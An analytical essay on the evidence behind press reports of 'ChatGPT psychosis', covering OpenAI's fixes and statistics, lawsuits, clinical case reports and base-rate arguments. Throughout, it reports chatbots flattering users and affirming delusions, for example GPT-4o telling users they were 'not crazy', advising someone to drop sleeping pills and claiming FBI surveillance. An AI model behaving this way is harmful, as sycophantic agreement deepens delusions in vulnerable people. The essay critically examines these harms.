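Frances's article appeared on 26 August, the day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The company published a blog post about helping people in distress the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI now acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This admission matters at least as much for delusions as for suicide, because the reported spirals ran over days or weeks of intense chat. Gizmodo credits the lawsuit with finally getting the company to take public action, but overlooks OpenAI's post of 4 August.

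### GPT-5 and its testers

GPT-5, the less validating model that replaced GPT-4o in August, also pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved and had criticised the screenshots in Futurism's first article, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues and gave advice suited to the particular condition instead of just recommending a crisis hotline. But it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation, which is a serious gap because the spirals develop over long conversations. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

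OpenAI updated GPT-5 again in October and described the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a sample exchange, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new model's reply states plainly that no aircraft or outside force can do that, acknowledges their fear, offers calming exercises, and suggests contacting a professional or a trusted friend. The post also reports three sets of results on psychosis, mania and related symptoms.

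| What OpenAI compared | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| October GPT-5 with August GPT-5, over 1,000 difficult test conversations | 92% of replies acceptable, up from 27% | OpenAI's automated evaluation |
| October GPT-5 with August GPT-5, difficult conversations in real use | 65% fewer unacceptable replies | OpenAI's own estimate |
| October GPT-5 with GPT-4o, 677 replies | 39% fewer unacceptable replies | Clinicians working with OpenAI |

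The jump from 27% to 92% is the result I trust least, because it measures how well the model follows OpenAI's own written rules, which the company also used to teach the model. OpenAI deliberately chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so neither percentage describes ordinary use. The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, a 39% fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, an older model that was supposed to be worse than the August GPT-5. That still leaves about six bad replies for every ten that GPT-4o gave. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the clinicians' judgement is a better guide to whether a reply would help a patient. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they graded.

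OpenAI responded to the problem of long chats by saying that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. It reported that figure among its results on self-harm and suicide. The post gives no equivalent figure for delusions, so it doesn't settle Vasan's objection.

### What the 0.07% figure measures

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. To make the estimate, the company wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside experts to review the guides, and looked for conversations that matched. The Times reports that a team led by Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analysed a statistical sample after GPT-5 came out. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number at about 560,000 people,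 based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors because the signs are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 100,000 users are in such an emergency and the system finds 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 30 of the other 99,950, it will report 70 people, or 0.07%. More than 40% of the flags would be false alarms, and the system would have missed ten people in an emergency. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in a footnote but doesn't publish its error rates there.

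Even if the 0.07% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. It includes people who were psychotic before they used ChatGPT and people whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor, but it misses people who never type their delusions. Psychosis occurs in any large population, so the figure would need to be compared with how often these signs appear among similar people who don't use a chatbot.

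The timing also makes it harder to check Futurism's claims against the figure, which describes a week in the months after GPT-5 became the default, while Futurism was writing about GPT-4o in the spring. The weekly figure also can't be converted into a yearly total without knowing how many people are counted in more than one week.

Gizmodo reported a larger number, roughly three million users with signs of serious mental health emergencies. It appears to have added the 0.07% to OpenAI's separate estimates for suicidal planning and emotional attachment, each 0.15%. OpenAI warns that these groups overlap, so the sum counts some people more than once. Strong attachment to a chatbot also isn't necessarily an emergency.

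### GPT-4o comes back, then goes

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, it reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. Days earlier, the company had admitted that GPT-4o missed signs of delusion. OpenAI later began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which should have reduced the risk, but only when its software detected that a conversation was sensitive.

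In mid-October Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Users could choose a friendlier personality, and verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations. Nick Turley's "Code Orange", which included a target for user growth, came the same month. OpenAI was trying to make ChatGPT warmer and more popular while outside testers were still finding problems in long chats, though this doesn't prove that it weakened its protections against delusions. Andrea Vallone, a safety researcher who had helped shape ChatGPT's responses to users in crisis, was due to leave at the end of the year.

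OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its stated reasons were that newer models now had the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% was hundreds of thousands of people. The company did not present the retirement as a safety measure, and in the same announcement it promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses". According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, software developers could still build on GPT-4o. This matters because Kirgis and colleagues had found that GPT-4o behaved worse through the developers' interface than in ChatGPT.

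OpenAI also introduced parental controls, alerts for parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves, and software that estimates whether a user is under 18. These are sensible responses to cases like Adam Raine's, but everyone in Futurism's articles whose age is known was an adult, so the measures would have done little for them. In October 2025, Heidecke told Platformer that OpenAI was still exploring ways to make it easy to message an emergency contact, which is closer to what their families needed.

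### How much of this was due to the press?

OpenAI's statements are the easiest part of its response to trace to press coverage, because reporters asked for them. The coverage probably also contributed to the break reminders. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI didn't use the idea until after reports of how severely some users were affected, but they don't say whether those reports came from journalists, users' emails or both.

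The evidence that the coverage changed anything else is weaker. OpenAI had hired the psychiatrist and begun work on tests for sycophancy before Futurism's first article. Heidecke was already describing his team's safety work to colleagues in June. GPT-5 and the August admissions came after the coverage, but they also came after many private complaints, and the late-August admission followed a lawsuit. Frances's claim that the media shamed OpenAI is plausible, but he offers no inside evidence for it. Coverage may have sped up work that was already under way. OpenAI cited usage and the newer models' personality when explaining GPT-4o's retirement.

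### The lawsuits

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court consolidated twelve cases against the company in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes Brooks v. OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, from an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, says the suits share the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product.

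These cases could provide a far better test than journalism of the claim that ChatGPT made people ill, because each side can demand complete chat logs and medical records. They had not reached that point by late 2026. In August, the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

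More lawsuits were filed in the meantime. In July 2026, *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) covered a complaint alleging that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later killed herself. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reported one by a man with bipolar disorder, who says the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

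On 14 October eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Encouraging paranoia and delusions is one of many alleged harms, which also include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement, much as Futurism had argued in June 2025.

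OpenAI's known defences have so far had little to do with whether ChatGPT worsens delusions. In a federal case over a murder-suicide, the company asked the judge to dismiss or pause the suit because a similar one was pending in state court. The judge refused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, which is not a delusion case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance in a case like Brooks's, because his beliefs appeared throughout the chat and, by Steven Adler's account, the company already had software that could have detected the problem.

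## How critics judged the reporting

Most of Futurism's critics accepted that the people in its stories were really in crisis. They argued about what to call these crises, what had caused them, how many of these people would have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and how much a news story can show. Only some of this criticism mentions Futurism by name. The rest is about press coverage in general and applies only partly to Dupré's articles.

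### Is "psychosis" the right word?

Derrick Hull, a clinical psychologist who was helping to build a therapy chatbot at Slingshot AI, preferred the term "AI delusions". He told Rolling Stone that he hadn't seen hallucinations or the other symptoms of psychosis in the reported cases. He cited a man who believed, much like Allan Brooks, that he had created new mathematics, but who stopped believing it as soon as Google's Gemini dismissed the idea. Hull said that people with schizophrenia don't regain insight that fast.

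A team based mainly at King's College London, including the psychosis specialist James MacCabe, reached a similar view. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 15 cases and found three recurring themes: spiritual revelation, a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment to an AI. They concluded that chatbots were reinforcing delusions, but that the evidence did not show chatbots causing new schizophrenia. Lead author Hamilton Morrin said the cases lacked the hallucinations and disordered thoughts that would suggest a more chronic illness, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

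However, the team took its cases largely from the press, including Dupré's reporting. A reporter interviewing a man's wife doesn't test him for hallucinations or disordered thought, so a news story that doesn't mention them is weak evidence that he had none. The man with the new high-stress job, one of Futurism's own cases, may have had more than delusions. He remembered "rambling, talking about mind reading, future-telling" before his wife called 911. Recovery wasn't always quick, either. Eugene Torres caught ChatGPT lying, but then immediately believed its confession.

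Delusions alone can also count as psychosis, and psychiatrists recognise delusional disorder, whose main symptom is delusions. Joseph Pierre told Futurism that "ChatGPT psychosis" was accurate, then added, "I would specifically emphasize the delusional part." He and Hull therefore disagree less than it seems. Hull's worry makes most sense if readers take "psychosis" to mean schizophrenia, and Futurism didn't claim in its 28 June article that ChatGPT gave anyone schizophrenia.

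Futurism's Landymore later defended the broader term "AI psychosis" in *Psychologist Says AI Is Causing Never-Before-Seen Types of Mental Disorder*. He granted that it might be "a slight misnomer" but argued that a shared name had helped people recognise the problem while there was little research on it. That defence is reasonable, since the name gave relatives something to search for. His headline is harder to defend, because Hull had predicted that new categories of disorder would exist "in the years ahead" and had not said that AI was already causing them.

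The name also causes problems for doctors. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis, complained that people now apply "AI psychosis" to any case involving AI. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, he said this obscures the patients whose illness a chatbot may really have started.

### Did the illness come first?

Dupré wrote in her first article that the truth was "likely somewhere in between" ChatGPT causing the crises and the crises causing the obsession with it. Most specialists who have written about the question since have reached similar conclusions. Ragy Girgis, who had criticised ChatGPT's replies in that article, co-wrote a psychiatry podcast's review of the evidence with Jutla, Onwuzulike and others. They treat the reported cases as the amplification of delusions.

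Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, object to "the framing of early media reports" without singling out Futurism. They think that in most cases the chatbot triggered, prolonged or formed the background to a change in belief, but was not its only cause. They also raise the possibility that heavy chatbot use is an early symptom. A man whose world has begun to feel frightening may sit up at night asking a chatbot for reassurance. His wife would see a healthy man start using ChatGPT, use it more and more, and then become delusional, whether ChatGPT had made him ill or he was already becoming ill when he turned to it.

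So a spouse can truthfully report "no prior history" for a man who was already becoming psychotic.

Sleep loss and isolation are the other main possible causes. Torous said that people in these cases often overuse AI, stay up all night and withdraw from others, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. But a chatbot can contribute to the sleep loss. In Futurism's Copilot case, a man with schizophrenia said he didn't want to sleep, and Copilot agreed to stay up with him. Even if a doctor correctly attributed his relapse to lost sleep, Copilot would still have contributed to it.

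In *AI Psychosis? Not So Fast*, the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Michael Halassa called the reporting by Futurism and The New York Times "extraordinary", but he disliked press coverage that cast AI as a predator manipulating its victims. Some of Futurism's language fits his complaint. Dupré wrote that Copilot "happily played along", and quoted a woman who called the technology "predatory" after her husband was involuntarily committed. Halassa thinks chatbots amplify what is already in a person's mind. A journal only records a strange theory, and people on a forum may push back, but a chatbot will elaborate on almost any line of thought, which can destabilise someone whose grip on reality is already fragile.

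He is right that none of this requires a chatbot to want anything. But his summary, that these systems "amplify us back to ourselves", leaves out what the chatbot adds. ChatGPT told one man that it had detected signs that the FBI was targeting him, and Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots build on their own earlier messages. Halassa also acknowledged that some of the people had no apparent history of mental illness, and thought this pattern might be unprecedented if it held up.

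In a 2026 paper in The Lancet Digital Health, Torous and two colleagues proposed separating these possibilities by sorting cases according to the chatbot's role. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) then applied those roles to 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee whose notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse.

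| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Vanderbilt patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms the person already has | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over time | 0 |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use was harmless, such as looking up recipes. There were only three catalysts among so many first episodes, perhaps because symptoms can build up before a person's first visit to a doctor. Most of the 28 also weren't new to psychiatry, since 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. The absence of co-authors is weaker evidence, because the raters read doctors' notes rather than chat logs, and a note is unlikely to show how a story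 grew over thousands of messages.

The roles also overlap, since a chatbot that invents a conspiracy with a man who has schizophrenia is both amplifier and co-author. Torous admits that the terminology is still messy. He wants doctors to ask whether the AI was the catalyst, which is the right question for Futurism's cases with no known psychiatric history. He thinks cases where it was are very rare and hard to prove from media reports.

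### Moral panic and the base rate

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so some will have a first psychotic episode soon after they start using it, whatever it tells them. Journalists and readers like stories about technology driving people mad, so coverage can grow even if psychosis doesn't become more common. Morrin thought some of the public commentary had "veered into moral panic territory", though he told The Independent that chatbot psychosis was a "genuine phenomenon".

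A rough calculation shows how much coincidence to expect. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies from many countries and estimated 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. Over three months, the expected number of new cases among ChatGPT's 500 million users would be:

$$500{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{26.6}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{4} \approx 33{,}000$$

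The true number could be much higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users aren't a random sample of the populations in those studies. But even if only one user in 100 has long, personal conversations with ChatGPT, and these people are no more prone to psychosis than anyone else, there would be about 330 new cases among them in three months. That is more than the roughly 250 claims of harm the Human Line Project had collected by early 2026. A first psychotic episode after weeks of heavy use is therefore not, by itself, evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

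By the same arithmetic, a real effect would be hard to see. If ChatGPT had raised the number of first episodes among its users by 10%, there would have been about 3,300 extra cases worldwide in three months, and few hospitals would have noticed. Torous says he expected a wave of patients after reading the news and that it never came. His experience is evidence against a huge epidemic, but not against an increase of that size.

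Coincidence can explain why someone who is becoming psychotic was using ChatGPT, but not why ChatGPT wrote "You are not crazy" or told Torres to give up his sleeping pills. Its training had rewarded agreement, and chatbots have sent such replies even to simulated users. The base-rate argument weakens the claim that ChatGPT made people ill, and it leaves Futurism without a good defense of its statement that the phenomenon was "extremely widespread", but it doesn't weaken the claim that ChatGPT affirmed delusions. A person can therefore think both that the coverage was a moral panic and that the training was badly at fault.

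Halassa also suspects social contagion. Once the press has described AI as dangerous, some people may cast themselves as its victims because that is easier than accepting a vulnerability of their own. This could have shaped the accounts that Futurism received after its first article. It is a less convincing explanation for the Reddit thread that Rolling Stone followed up in May 2025, because that thread began before most of the coverage.

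*AI psychosis is not a new threat*, an academic commentary, places the cases in a longer history of delusions about the media and calls them "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". But it concludes that chatbots differ from earlier media because they can take part in a delusion more easily.

### What the news stories rested on

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026), published in JMIR Mental Health, is the most systematic assessment of the press coverage. It reviews 71 news articles, found mainly through Google News, about 36 cases. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, such as an earlier illness or stress in the person's life. In more than half, the person's psychiatric history was unknown or missing. Of the 61 articles whose main evidence the coders recorded, 34 relied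 on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents.

The articles were worded more carefully than those figures might suggest. To describe the link between chatbot and harm, 33 of the 61 used "alleged", 14 used "contributed to", and only five used "caused". The headlines were less careful, and the coders judged 29 of the 71 alarmist.

The review did not evaluate Futurism's June articles, because its sample runs from 16 September 2025 to 19 January 2026. By then the coverage had also changed. Futurism's June stories came mostly from friends and relatives and were mainly about delusions. In the review's sample, suicide was the most common outcome, and nearly all the articles with information about legal action mentioned a lawsuit. Lawyers can give reporters a ready-made story with transcripts, so cases that reach court get more attention. The review also calculates its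 percentages by article, so a death that several outlets covered counts several times.

Dupré's articles would do better than most of the sample on alternative explanations. She discussed the possibility that the crises came first, mentioned existing diagnoses and described sleep loss as a known risk. Her articles would do no better on medical documents, which matters much more for the claim that ChatGPT made people ill than for the claim that it affirmed their delusions.

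Hudon also points out that doctors often first learn of rare harms from individual reports, long before anyone runs a proper study. Researchers were slow here. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots with invented users.

### What doctors found later

Pierre, who had assessed cases for Futurism, then published one from clinical practice with three colleagues. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not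 replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with her brother.

The doctors had a medical history, chat logs and a record of treatment, all of which Futurism's articles lacked. They also saw signs that Hull said were missing from the press cases. Ms. A was disorganised, with pressured speech and thoughts that jumped rapidly from one idea to the next. She improved on antipsychotic medication and went home after seven days.

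Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant she took for her attention disorder. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she became delusional again. By then ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions returned largely without its encouragement. That relapse suggests she could become psychotic without an agreeable chatbot. Pierre and colleagues still concluded from the logs that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the first episode. Their case is good evidence that a chatbot can help a new delusion develop, but it can't show whether she would have stayed well without the chatbot.

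In two other reports, something besides the chatbot clearly came first or contributed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice during a manic episode brought on by drugs. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot after his treatment started.

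Larger collections of cases provide little evidence about cause. In August 2025, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the same university as Pierre, posted that he had seen a dozen people hospitalised after "losing touch with reality because of AI". He qualified that causal-sounding phrase in the same thread, naming sleep loss, drugs and mood episodes as other factors and calling AI "the trigger, but not the gun". Dupré included those qualifications in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*, but the headline's "wave" is a strong word for twelve patients seen by one psychiatrist.

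By November, The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, according to an extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reported that the newspaper later heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose experiences were overwhelmingly negative. These findings make it very unlikely that Futurism had found only a few freak cases, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many users or patients the cases came from.

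### How common is it?

Researchers can calculate a rate from health records because they know the total number of patients. A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, including 11, or about 2 in every 10,000 patients, whose delusions seemed to have worsened, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research and had warned in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions, called the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He also said that the study does not prove that chatbots caused the harm, and that some of the increase in such notes over time probably reflects greater awareness among staff.

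The 28 Vanderbilt patients were among 215,712 people who had received mental health care, a rate of 1.3 in 10,000. The two results are close, but both are probably too low, because a case appears only if the patient mentions the chatbot and staff record it. Both results also describe psychiatric patients, not ChatGPT users in general. Bergson and colleagues are wrong to say their figure "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, because theirs covers patients over more than three years and OpenAI's covers users in a single week.

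Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits the idea that a sycophantic model made things worse, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were also growing quickly over the same period.

The best-known estimate of how common AI psychosis is in the general population comes from Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, for which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked his blog's readers about cases among their friends and family. From 4,156 responses, he estimated a yearly rate of about 1 in 10,000 on a loose definition and 1 in 100,000 on a strict one, according to a summary by the blogger lennxa, *in search of ai psychosis*. His readers aren't typical of the public, they were judging other people's mental health, and at rates this low a few mistaken answers would change the result.

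If those rates applied to ChatGPT's 500 million users, between 5,000 and 50,000 of them would be affected each year. That would be a serious public health problem, but even the higher figure is only one user in 10,000, which few readers would call "extremely widespread".
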